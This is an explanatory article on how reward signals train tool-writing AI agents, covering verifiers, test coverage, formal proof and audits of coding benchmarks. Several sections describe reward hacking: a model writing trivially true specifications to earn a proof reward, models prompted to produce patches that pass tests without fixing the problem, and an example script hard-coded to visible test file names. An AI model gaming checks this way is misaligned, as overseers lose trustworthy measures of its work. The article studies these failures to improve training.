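# Reward design for AI agents that write their own tools

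## Agents that write their own tools, and how rewards train them

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step, it issues a command or calls a tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Early agents chose from a fixed list of tools prepared by a developer, such as a web search or a calculator. Many current agents also write their own programs during a task, and some save those programs to use again later. Developers improve these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward design is deciding what that number should measure. This is fairly simple when the task is a sum with one right answer, but much harder when the agent produces new software that somebody may run again on different data.

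### Tools, schemas and scripts

A tool is a function with a described interface that an agent can call. The machine-readable description is the tool's schema: its name, its parameters and their types, usually with a sentence on what it does. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, give a very small example of a good tool, which counts the ones in the binary form of a number:

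```python
def count_one_bits(n):
    return bin(n).count('1')
```

A schema for it could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "count_one_bits",
  "description": "Count the 1 bits of a non-negative integer",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"n": {"type": "integer"}},
    "required": ["n"]
  }
}
```

Suppose a user wants to know how many ones are in the binary form of 76,778,227. The agent writes the tool's name and the argument, and the software around the model runs the function and returns 14. The agent often sees only the schema, not the two lines of Python, so a correct function with a vague or mismatched schema is still a bad tool. Tam and colleagues point out that this function gives wrong results for negative numbers. The caller's only warning is the word "non-negative" in the schema above.

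An agent that calls a given tool only picks a name from the list and fills in the arguments, and the developer is responsible for the code. In programmatic tool calling, the agent writes a program, but the program may act only through functions from an approved catalogue. A throwaway script has no such restriction, and the agent writes it, runs it for the task at hand and discards it. To store a tool, the agent must also give the script an interface, save it, and later call it with arguments that did not exist when it wrote the code.

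Current agents often write scripts but reuse few of them. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 105 long desktop tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, with access to only a command line and a file system. The agent saved at least one code file in 89 of the tasks (84.8%). Of the 776 executable files it produced, 192 (24.7%) appeared in two or more separate commands. In one task, the agent had to find medical records among the files on a desktop, so it wrote a tool that combined all the images into one picture it could read at once.

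The best controlled comparison found no benefit from keeping tools across tasks. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on two benchmarks of office work under five interfaces. A plain command line outscored a catalogue of ready-made tools by 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points on one benchmark and by 4.8 to 7.4 on the other. They then gave the agents a directory that persisted between tasks, with prompts encouraging them to build reusable tools in it. The agents built between 10 and 32 tools per benchmark and used 44% to 100% of them in later tasks, yet average scores changed by only −2.3 to +1.3 points, within the noise. GPT-5.5's calls to its stored tools failed more often than its fresh commands did. The plain command line may have left little for a tool library to add. But Mak and colleagues only prompted the models to write reusable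 tools, and no reward had shaped the tools they wrote.

### From prompting to training

Early systems made tools through prompting alone. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2023) described LATM, a system that split the work between an expensive model and a cheap one. GPT-4 wrote a general Python function for a task from three worked examples, with a few retries if the code crashed. It then wrote unit tests from three more examples. When a test failed, GPT-4 corrected the function call in the test but not the function itself, so this step mainly produced examples of how to turn a question into a call. Finally, GPT-4 packaged the function with the sample calls, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the package on all later questions of that type. For a puzzle about the order of five objects, the tool tried every ordering and kept the one that fitted the clues. The two models together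 performed about as well as GPT-4 doing both jobs, at a much lower cost.

*Voyager* (2023) applied a similar idea to the video game Minecraft. Its agent kept a growing library of executable skills, and improved each program through repeated prompting with error messages and game feedback before adding it. CRAFT, by Yuan and colleagues, built toolboxes for particular domains. According to the survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), it collected GPT-4's code solutions to specific tasks and abstracted them into reusable snippets. CRAFT then searched for tools in two ways, according to the review *Applying Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2026). It compared the new problem with the problem behind each tool, and it guessed the name and documentation of a suitable tool and looked for matches. TroVE (2024) had its own procedure for deriving and verifying tools.

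All of these systems used a frozen model, meaning that its weights never changed. If GPT-4 wrote a poor tool, the system could discard it or ask again, but the same model would write the next one. Tam and colleagues' main criticism of this earlier work is that tool quality was a by-product of prompting and nothing optimised it directly.

*Tool-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to act by writing Python code, whereas most earlier training had used fixed-format calls to given tools. The model's scripts were still discarded after use. Three months later, *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a method that rewards reuse. SAGE gives the agent two similar tasks in a row. The agent solves the first by writing a function and calling it, and if the function runs without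 error, it stays available for the second. Each task earns an ordinary reward between 0 and 1. If the agent solves the second task with the help of a function from the first, the second attempt earns an extra point. The first attempt also earns an extra point if it succeeded, which rewards the agent for writing a function that proved useful later.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, a SAGE-trained model with 32 billion parameters completed all three tasks in 60.7% of scenarios, compared with 51.8% for a model trained by reinforcement learning without the library, and it generated fewer than half as many tokens. Other parts of the setup also contributed. The untrained model followed the library instructions so poorly that Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples from stronger models. In the main evaluation, they told the agent which tasks belonged together, so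 it did not have to search for the right function.

In 2026 Tam and colleagues rewarded a single model both for writing tools and for calling them. *Tool-R0* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a generator that invents tool descriptions and matching tasks, but no code implements the tools. *ModHarness-RL* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surrounds the agent with two learned programs. One shortens the agent's history and stays fixed throughout training, while the other inserts advice when the agent repeats a mistake and changes as the agent learns. A separate model writes both programs, and new advice is kept only if it raises the score on training tasks set aside for the purpose. The reward selects among the programs and trains the agent, but it doesn't train the model that writes the programs.

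### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), given the prompt and everything written so far. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, from prompt to final result, including all the commands and outputs in between. A verifier is any procedure that assigns a reward to a rollout.

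The systems just described nearly all use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it. Training starts from one prompt, say a request for a tool that counts ones. The policy makes several attempts at it, and because it picks tokens partly at random, the attempts differ. Zhang and colleagues keep 16 attempts per question. The scripts run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage outside, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

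A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. A_i is the group-relative advantage, which measures how much better or worse attempt i did than the group's average. If two of four scripts pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and the other two fail and get 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantage is then +1 for each script that passes and −1 for each that fails.

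The last step shifts the probabilities. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Every token that the policy wrote in an attempt carries that attempt's advantage, while text that a tool returned does not count, since the policy did not produce it. To keep a single update from going too far, GRPO works with the ratio ρ between a token's new and old probability, and for each token it maximises

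min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" holds ρ inside the given range. With ε at 0.2, for instance, a good attempt's token gains nothing more once it is 20% likelier than before. Many versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of itself. Then the cycle starts again with fresh attempts.

If all four scripts pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the starting model answered correctly in 20% to 80% of its tries. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two scripts had passed and two had failed. Once all the scripts in a group are correct, a minor bonus for a quality such as brevity can therefore produce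 advantages as large as those for correctness. Wang and colleagues leave out the division, so the same four rewards would give advantages of only ±0.05.

Suppose one of the two scripts that passed counts the ones and stops, while the other also copies every input into a file and leaves it on the disk. The tests check only the answers, so both scripts have an advantage of +1, and training makes both more likely. It reinforces the line that copies the inputs as much as the line that counts. Training does not protect good habits that the score ignores. Such a habit may still survive, because the policy had it at the start and the penalty on drift keeps the policy near its starting point (SAGE drops that penalty too). But if the habit lowers the reward, for example because a careful script rejects an odd input that a test expects it to accept, the comparison within the group will gradually remove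 it.

### Verifiers and proxies

The choice of verifier therefore matters a great deal. The simplest kind is a fixed rule, like the one in SAGE that subtracts a point when the agent ends a task without writing any code. Tests run the script on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with known answers. They are harder to cheat when they are held out, meaning the policy cannot see them while it writes. A trained reward model is a separate network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of outputs to predict which output they would prefer. An LLM judge is a language model that follows instructions to grade the rollout, often with a rubric, a list of criteria to score one by one. A person can also read or try the script and rate it, but people are too slow and expensive to grade every rollout in a training run.

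Developers often mix these. Zhang and colleagues use a small LLM judge to score the final answer 1, 0.5 or 0, then add up to 0.3 for code that parses and up to 0.3 for code that runs without errors. A rollout with a wrong answer still earns 0.6 if all its code runs. They chose the extra terms to encourage reliable code, which is reasonable, but running without errors is a proxy for reliability. A proxy is a quantity that the verifier can measure, used in place of the one the designer cares about.

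Every verifier in the list measures a proxy, including the person, who may approve a tidy script that does the wrong thing. Open-ended office work often has no ready-made check, so somebody has to draft one. *Reward Engine* (2026) warns that the draft can be wrong, for instance by reading the wrong column of a spreadsheet or accepting a near miss, and calls for testing every check on labelled counterexamples before an agent relies on it. An untested check can do more harm in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the policy makes thousands of attempts and GRPO reinforces whichever ones score well, including those that score well by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gets a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as by writing a script that just looks up the answers to the tests.

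## Why a written script is harder to score than a choice among given tools

Scoring is easiest when the agent only chooses from a fixed list of tools. Suppose the list contains `move_old_files`, and a user wants logs older than 30 days to go from one folder to another. Somebody can write down the correct call in advance:

```json
{"name": "move_old_files",
 "arguments": {"folder": "/srv/logs",
               "min_age_days": 30,
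               "destination": "/srv/archive"}}
```

The verifier then compares the agent's call with this reference answer, piece by piece.

### Scoring a call against a reference answer

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, worked out such a comparison in detail. They trained models on 4,000 examples with reference calls, and split longer conversations so that each example asks for a single step. Part of their reward is for format: 1 if the output has the required fields in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The rest is for correctness and adds up three scores:

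- r_name is the number of tool names that appear in both the agent's calls and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either.
- r_param is the same ratio for parameter names, worked out for each reference call and summed.
- r_value is the number of parameters whose value equals the reference value.

If there are several calls, the verifier pairs them with the reference calls in whatever way gives the highest total, R_max. The best possible total, S_max, is 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the number of their parameters. The reward is then

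R_correct = 6 · R_max / S_max − 3

R_final = R_format + R_correct

Correctness therefore runs from −3 to 3, and the total reward from −3 to 4. Suppose the agent calls `move_old_files` with a minimum age of 3 days instead of 30. It gets 1 point for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 2 for the values, for a total of 4 out of 5. Its correctness score is 1.8 and its reward is 2.8, while a perfect call earns 4.

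Qian and colleagues then made the correctness score coarser in steps, until only an exact match of the whole set of calls scored anything. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a tool-calling benchmark, the coarsest version reduced the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 46.2% to 36.7%. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters fell from 44.1% to 36.0%, but a Qwen model of the same size lost only 1.6 points. They explain that strict rewards give a sparse signal. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of near misses that all get the same score. The smallest model's accuracy also dropped to 39.5% when the maximum reward for format was as high as for correctness, and to 33.2% with a bonus for longer reasoning.

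In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found the opposite about partial credit. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 84.8% on the single-turn parts of BFCL when only a fully correct output earned a reward, and 82.6% when the right format earned 0.2 and the right tool name another 0.2. They suspect that partial credit taught the model to collect points for superficial matches. However, their partial credit was cruder than ToolRL's and gave nothing for correct parameters.

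In a newer comparison, partial credit worked best when it was conditional. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ToolRL's data with three different rewards. On API-Bank, another tool-calling benchmark, the model reached 60.5% with an all-or-nothing reward, 64.3% with ToolRL's reward and 66.7% with a gated reward. The gated reward gives no credit for parameters unless the tool name is right, and none for values unless the parameter names are right.

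The gate fixes a flaw in ToolRL's published formula, which gives partial credit for calling the wrong tool. If the agent calls a tool named `delete_old_files` with the right folder and the right age, the formula gives it nothing for the name, two thirds of a point for the parameter names and 2 points for the values. The correctness score is then 0.2, slightly above the middle of the scale, for a call that destroys the user's files. Under the gated reward, the call itself earns nothing. Liu and colleagues were testing their own method, but their result also suggests that model size alone does not explain the Nemotron finding, since both teams used models of 7 billion parameters.

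### When several calls are right

Even with a reference answer, the verifier can make mistakes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnvFactory* that an agent can often look up two things in either order, and that a parameter such as `limit` may have many equally good values. A verifier that requires the reference sequence rejects some correct answers (false negatives). The opposite error, accepting a wrong answer, is a false positive.

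Xu and colleagues mark the arguments whose values do not matter, and they also compare the state of the database after the agent has finished with the state it should be in:

R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

R_traj measures how closely the agent's calls match the reference calls, R_state measures how closely the final databases match, and P_length penalises needlessly long sequences. The model did best on BFCL when R_traj and R_state had equal weight, and worse when the reward used only one of them. One likely reason is that a call that only reads information leaves the database unchanged, so the final state is the same whether or not the agent made the call.

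The score also barely reflects how wrong an argument is. ToolRL's formula penalizes a minimum age of 3 days as much as one of 31 days, although the first would archive most of this month's logs and the second is off by a day. A plain text comparison treats `/srv/logs/` as wrong because of the final slash, even though it is the same folder as `/srv/logs`.

Sometimes the reference is wrong. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) had five models answer each example and discarded those where no model fully matched the reference, because the question or the reference was probably faulty. They also note that most methods need verified reference calls, which limits their use in areas where nobody has written any.

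### Five scripts for one request

Now suppose the list has no suitable tool, and the agent has to write one. In this invented example, the request is "write a tool that moves log files older than 30 days from a given folder to an archive". A log file here is any file whose name ends in `.log`, and its age is the time since it last changed. The policy makes five attempts. Script A works:

```python
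import shutil, time
from pathlib import Path

def archive_old_logs(folder, archive):
    cutoff = time.time() - 30 * 24 * 60 * 60
    Path(archive).mkdir(parents=True, exist_ok=True)
    for f in list(Path(folder).glob("*.log")):
        if f.stat().st_mtime < cutoff:
            shutil.move(str(f), archive)
```

The other four have different faults:

- Script B works only for the file names in the visible tests. It looks for `app.log` and `db.log` and ignores everything else.
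- Script C deletes the old files instead of moving them.
- Script D works, but it builds a shell command from the folder name. If the name contains a semicolon followed by another command, the computer runs that command as well.
- Script E works, but it rescans the whole folder for every file. With 10,000 files, it reads 100 million entries.

The verifier has to judge what a script does. It cannot use one correct script as an answer key, because infinitely many other programs do the same job. A programmer could rename the variables, replace the loop or use a different library. An incorrect script could also match the answer key in everything but its last line, so a verifier that compared text would score it higher than a correct script written in another style.

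Some rewards avoid the problem by checking only what is easy to check. *SEARL* (2026), which describes agents that store the tools they create, gives one reward when a new tool follows the required registration format and another when a tool call runs and returns a valid output. In Tool-R1, Zhang and colleagues add points for code that parses and runs. Such rewards teach a model to write working code, but all five scripts could earn them in full.

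Tests can tell some of the scripts apart, depending on what they check:

| Script | Runs without error | Visible test: old logs have left the folder | Held-out test: old logs with new names are in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | yes | yes |
| E | yes | yes | yes |

If the reward depends only on the visible test, all five scripts get 1 and the policy learns nothing. With the held-out test, the advantage is about +0.82 for A, D and E and −1.22 for B and C. Training then discourages B and C, but it reinforces the security hole in D and the slow loop in E as well as the good code in A.

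### Why no program can check every script

No program can determine for every script whether it is correct. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns what programs do, rather than how their text looks. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour.

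In the log example, suppose script A first runs another program, P, which only does a calculation. The script archives the logs if P eventually stops, but never moves a file if P runs forever. A checker that was always right about such scripts could be used to determine whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

Even so, a person or a proof tool can show that one particular script is correct, and script A is short enough for that. A checker can also be safe but incomplete, rejecting every script it cannot prove correct, including some that are correct (false negatives). Checking a script's text is still easy, for example to see whether it contains a delete command. The verifier can also set a time limit, stopping a script after ten seconds and counting it as a failure.

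*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) cites the theorem to support its claim that a perfect verifier for coding agents is not a realistic target. The claim is reasonable, but for a short script like this one, a bigger obstacle than the theorem is that nobody can try every input. Another is that the request leaves out much of what the user wants, so even a perfect checker would need somebody to specify the correct behaviour.

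### Tests only sample behaviour

A script can pass many tests and still be wrong. Suppose one attempt uses the Unix command `find` with the option `-mtime +30` to select logs more than 30 days old. This looks right, but `find` ignores fractions of a day, so the option selects only files that are at least 31 days old and misses a log that is 30 and a half days old. If each test uses one log file with a random age between 0 and 100 days, the script is wrong on 1% of inputs.

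Each test then passes with probability 0.99. The probability that 16 independent tests all pass is

0.99^16 ≈ 0.85

so the faulty script gets full marks about 85% of the time. To bring this below 5%, the number of tests n must satisfy

0.99^n < 0.05, or n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 tests. For any small error rate p, the number is roughly 3/p, so a script that fails on one input in a thousand needs about 3,000 tests.

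This calculation assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the inputs the tool will receive in use, that the expected results are correct, and that the script does not depend on the tests. Script B breaks the last assumption because it passes any number of visible tests that use the same two file names. Well-chosen tests can do much better than random ones. A single file aged 30 and a half days exposes the `find` error, while a thousand files that are all a year old never will. Real test suites fall between these extremes.

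Tam and colleagues score each tool during training on 16 held-out questions, and the reward is the fraction answered correctly. Scored this way, the `find` script would average 0.99, compared with 1 for script A. Over many attempts, training would still favour A, but only slightly.

### Later use and effects on the surroundings

The value of a stored tool also depends on what happens when an agent calls it later. If Script A's schema describes its two parameters only as "path 1" and "path 2", a caller might swap the folders and move old files out of the archive.

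For this reason, Tam and colleagues give the tool to an evaluator model, which tries to answer the held-out questions with it. An answer counts only if the evaluator called the tool successfully, so a good answer worked out in text alone adds nothing to the tool's score. This measures usefulness more directly than testing the code alone, but it takes far more computation than comparing a tool call with a reference. With 8 attempts per prompt and 16 questions per attempt, a single prompt can require 128 evaluator runs.

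The score also depends on the evaluator's skill, because a good tool can score badly if the evaluator uses it poorly. Tam and colleagues use a periodically updated copy of the policy as the evaluator, so that it improves along with the tools. They recognise that this makes the evaluation partly circular. If the policy and its copy interpret "path 1" in the same unusual way, the tool may score well even though other callers would misinterpret it.

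A script can also change things that no test checks, since only its permissions limit what it does. Script C passes a test that checks only the original folder. Checking the archive catches Script C, but misses a script that moves the files correctly and also uploads a copy to another computer. The Qwen Team similarly notes that tests for software repairs examine only the final state of the code, not how the agent got there.

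Xu and colleagues can compare final states because they built each environment around a database whose contents they had defined. An ordinary computer has no single database that records its complete state, so the verifier would have to monitor the file system, the network and every running process, and then determine which changes the task needed.

### What running the code adds

Scripts do have one important advantage, which is that the verifier can run them. When a call differs from the reference, a simple comparison shows only the mismatch. A failed run can show the line where the script stopped, the error message, the files that changed and the time it took. Xu and colleagues used this kind of feedback to build the 842 tools in their environments. One agent wrote the code, and another tested whether each tool matched its description, ran, returned the expected result and changed the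 database correctly. If a test failed, the testing agent wrote a report that located the fault and suggested a fix. The agents repeated this until every test passed or they ran out of allowed revisions.

Running the code also removes the need for a reference program. In the log example, the verifier can create files of known ages, run the script and check where they end up. It can also check a general rule without knowing where any particular file belongs. For example, checking that the two folders together contain as many files after the run as before is enough to catch script C.

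The detail in an error report helps an agent only if the agent can read it. Xu and colleagues' agents read the error reports and revised the code, whereas GRPO receives only one number for each attempt. An agent that can run its script during a rollout can read the error and repair the code before the verifier scores the result. If it submits the script without running it, a typo and a completely wrong approach may both get a reward of 0.

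## Correctness: from code that runs to code that does the task

A verifier can tell a typo from a wrong approach by checking each script in stages. The early checks catch only obvious faults, and the later ones let fewer wrong scripts through but take more work. Script B moves only `app.log` and `db.log`, and the table shows which checks it passes.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss | Script B |
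|---|---|---|---|
| The code parses | Typos in the grammar of the code | A script that does nothing | passes |
| It runs without error | Crashes on the input at hand | Wrong results | passes |
| Visible tests | Wrong results on known inputs | Scripts that work only on those inputs | passes |
| Held-out tests | Scripts that work only on the visible inputs | Cases that nobody thought of | fails |
| Property-based tests | Violations of a general rule on many random inputs | Rules that nobody wrote down | fails if the rule is strong enough |
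| Comparison with a reference program | Any difference on the inputs tried | Errors that the reference shares | fails |
| Formal proof | Any violation of the specification, on every input | Mistakes in the specification | fails if the specification is strong enough |

### Running and testing the script

Code that parses and runs without error can still contain a bug. When Python loads a file that defines a function, it does not execute the function's body. If script A had `shutil.mov` instead of `shutil.move`, the file would still parse and load. The function would also run without error on a folder with no old logs, because Python reaches the faulty line only when there is a file to move.

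Visible tests catch this mistake if one of them contains an old log, but they can't catch B. A held-out test catches B only if it differs from the visible tests in the right way, such as by using a new file name. Reusing `app.log` with a different age isn't enough.

With a property-based test, nobody has to think of each case. The author writes a general rule, and a program generates random inputs and checks that the rule holds. For the log tool, the rule is that the archive ends up with exactly the old logs and the folder keeps everything else:

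```python
import os, random, tempfile, time
from pathlib import Path

def check_once(tool):
    root = Path(tempfile.mkdtemp())
    folder, archive = root / "logs", root / "archive"
    folder.mkdir()
    archive.mkdir()
    move, stay = set(), set()
    for i in range(20):
        name = f"file{i}" + random.choice([".log", ".txt"])
        age = random.uniform(0, 60)  # days
        (folder / name).write_text(name)
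        changed = time.time() - age * 24 * 60 * 60
        os.utime(folder / name, (changed, changed))
        (move if name.endswith(".log") and age > 30 else stay).add(name)
    tool(str(folder), str(archive))
    assert {f.name for f in archive.iterdir()} == move
    assert {f.name for f in folder.iterdir()} == stay
```

B fails whenever the folder contains an old log, since none of the generated names is `app.log` or `db.log`. Each file has a one in four chance of being an old log, so B passes with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. The same test can detect the error in the `find` script from the previous section, which misses logs between 30 and 31 days old. One random folder reveals that error about 15% of the time, but 20 folders reveal it about 96% of the time.

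A rule that is too weak will accept faulty scripts. Comparing the total number of files before and after the run catches C but would accept B, because a file that stays put doesn't change the total. The stricter rule in the code checks only names, so it would accept a script that empties each log while moving it. The generator never produces a folder name with a semicolon, so it cannot expose the security hole in D.

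### Comparing with a reference program

If a correct program already exists, the verifier can run it and the agent's program on the same inputs and compare the results. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used this method to look for wrong code that passes its tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests and the developers' own fix, called the gold patch.

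Rajan took 49 of the problems and asked a model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. A second model wrote short programs that ran each passing patch and the gold patch on 6 to 12 inputs. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the problems had a passing patch that behaved differently from the gold patch. The share rose to 57.8% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. One of these patches closely resembles B because it applies certain encryption settings only for the exact file names in the test. All 49 problems came from two projects, so the shares may not hold for the whole benchmark.

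A script can differ from the reference and still be correct. Rajan also checked 873 patches from the training data of a coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the gold patch on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the problem description mentions. A model classified about a third of this second group as wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. Most of the others in the group differed in harmless ways, such as the order or formatting of the results. No person checked these classifications, but they suggest that a reward for matching the reference exactly would reject many correct scripts.

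### Proof as a reward

Unlike tests and comparisons, a formal proof covers every input. It is a mathematical argument that the code meets a written specification, and a program called a proof checker confirms that the argument is valid. For the log tool, let F and A be the files in the folder and the archive before the run, F′ and A′ the files there afterwards, and M the old logs in F. The specification is then

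F′ = F \ M and A′ = A ∪ M

In words, the old logs leave the folder and join the archive, and nothing else changes. Nobody can prove this for B, since a folder with an old `web.log` breaks both equations. But suppose the specification says only that no file disappears:

F′ ∪ A′ = F ∪ A

Now B has a valid proof, and so does a script that does nothing.

*Re:Form* (2025) describes a training run with this problem. The reward came from the proof checker of Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for specifications. The model wrote a specification for a given piece of code and earned a reward if the checker could verify that the two were consistent. The model exploited this by writing weak specifications that were trivially true. The researchers then added a reward for stronger specifications, which allow fewer behaviours.

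A proof checker cannot check whether a specification matches what the user wanted. A person has to read the specification or approve a reference specification to compare it with. This review can raise questions that the request left open. For example, script A stops with an error if the archive already holds a file of the same name, so a proof of A needs the assumption that this never happens. Only the user can decide whether that assumption is acceptable.

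Proof is still a minor source of reward for code. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes the work on program verifiers as newer and less extensive than the work on mathematical theorem proving. It also warns that all of these methods reward the checker's verdict, which a policy can learn to obtain by other means.

### How often the tests are wrong

Most training for coding agents therefore relies on tests, and many of the tests are faulty. The largest audits cover software-engineering tasks, in which an agent fixes a bug or adds a feature in an existing project. Dataset builders usually check that a task's tests fail on the original code and pass with the gold patch, but this doesn't establish whether the tests judge other patches correctly.

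*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined that question in three public training sets. Of 21,099 tasks, 17,861 passed the usual check. For each of these, an agent received the problem description, the tests and the gold patch. It then wrote some patches that were wrong but plausible, like those a programmer might write from the description alone, and others that solved the problem differently from the gold patch. The agent ran its patches through the scoring code that computes the training reward.

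In 5,351 tasks (30.0%), a wrong patch earned the full reward. One task was to rename the class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. The agent added the line `EnumType = EnumMeta`, which doesn't rename the class, and passed all 20 tests. Another task involved a function that should invert black-and-white images. Its test called the function but didn't check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned the full reward.

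Another 3,143 tasks (17.6%) had tests that were too strict. In one, a program's help text left out an option. The agent added the option to the text that the program prints, but the test also required the function to return the text, so the patch scored 0.

The 30% figure could be too low, because an agent can fail to find a successful wrong patch even when one exists. It could also be too high, because the agent itself decided which patches were wrong, and nobody reran its patches to confirm its reports.

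The training experiments suggest that the labels are useful. Liu and colleagues kept 7,500 tasks in which the description, the tests and the gold patch agreed. In 1,233 of them, the agent had first rewritten the description to mention something that the tests required. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these tasks and, separately, the same model on 7,500 others from the same sources. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained on the filtered tasks scored higher at all five checkpoints, by 1.3 to 7.5 percentage points according to Snowflake, the company behind the project. Filtering ordinary data would probably help less, because the audit had rejected about 91% of the comparison set, whereas 42% of the tasks that passed the usual check were good enough to keep.

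A second experiment avoids this problem by training two models on the same 4,889 tasks. Liu and colleagues trained one with the original loose tests and the other with stronger tests that an agent had written. After 200 steps, the model with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified, while the other model's best score up to step 350 was 55.5%. But the model with the stronger tests scored lower on its training tasks. By step 250, it had solved 29.0% of them on all eight attempts, compared with 40.9% for the other model. Part of that gap probably came from wrong patches that the original tests accepted.

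Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run, and the effect may depend on the tasks. Rajan cites an experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which leaky tests changed held-out performance by only 0.20 points. He also found that 61.9% of the repair tests a model wrote for him rejected the gold patch, so repairs need checking. Liu and colleagues accepted a repaired set of tests only if it passed the gold patch and failed the original code.

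OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks mostly found the opposite fault, tests that reject correct solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

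The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and the other 362 may contain more.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), while engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). Tests that let incomplete solutions pass affected only 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

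The audits cover different tasks, but their methods may also explain why the *Arctic-SWE* audit found so many more loose tests. When a test is too strict, good models keep failing it, and somebody eventually looks into why. A loose test can go unnoticed until somebody writes a wrong patch and runs it.

### Clear instructions and matching tests

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team rates each task on two qualities. Instruction clarity is whether the description tells an engineer enough to attempt the task. Instruction-test alignment is whether the tests check what the description asks for. One task fails on clarity because its entire description is "do-while loop", yet its tests also require support for an unrelated operator. Another, which asks for code to delete a dataset, fails on alignment because its test expects an output message with a typo.

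The team built an agent that explores the project, reads the tests and rates both qualities, and then compared its ratings with human labels. Precision is the share of the agent's positive ratings that were right, and recall is the share of actual positives that it found. Given worked examples and the gold patch, the agent reached 100% precision and 83.1% recall on clarity, and 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall on alignment. If a positive alignment rating means that the tests match the description, as the name suggests, about one in four tasks that the agent rated positively on alignment had mismatched tests.

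The ratings also showed that many tasks that seemed hard were low-quality. Low-quality tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks a Qwen model never solved than of those it usually solved. A developer who keeps the unsolved tasks to challenge the next model may therefore be collecting broken ones.

The Qwen Team then trained a model with and without the filter. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues found a gain on SWE-bench Verified, but they compared good tasks with mostly rejected ones, which makes a difference easier to detect.

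### What wrong rewards teach the policy

Suppose a verifier makes its mistakes at random. It accepts a wrong script with probability p (a false positive) and rejects a correct one with probability q (a false negative). On average, a correct script then earns more than a wrong one by

(1 − q) − p

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the difference is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. Training still favours correct scripts, but with a weaker signal.

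Faulty tests are worse than this because their mistakes are systematic, so a test that accepts B accepts it every time. B then has a positive advantage whenever another attempt in its group fails, so it becomes more common and the policy learns to write scripts for particular file names. This can happen without the policy tampering with the tests.

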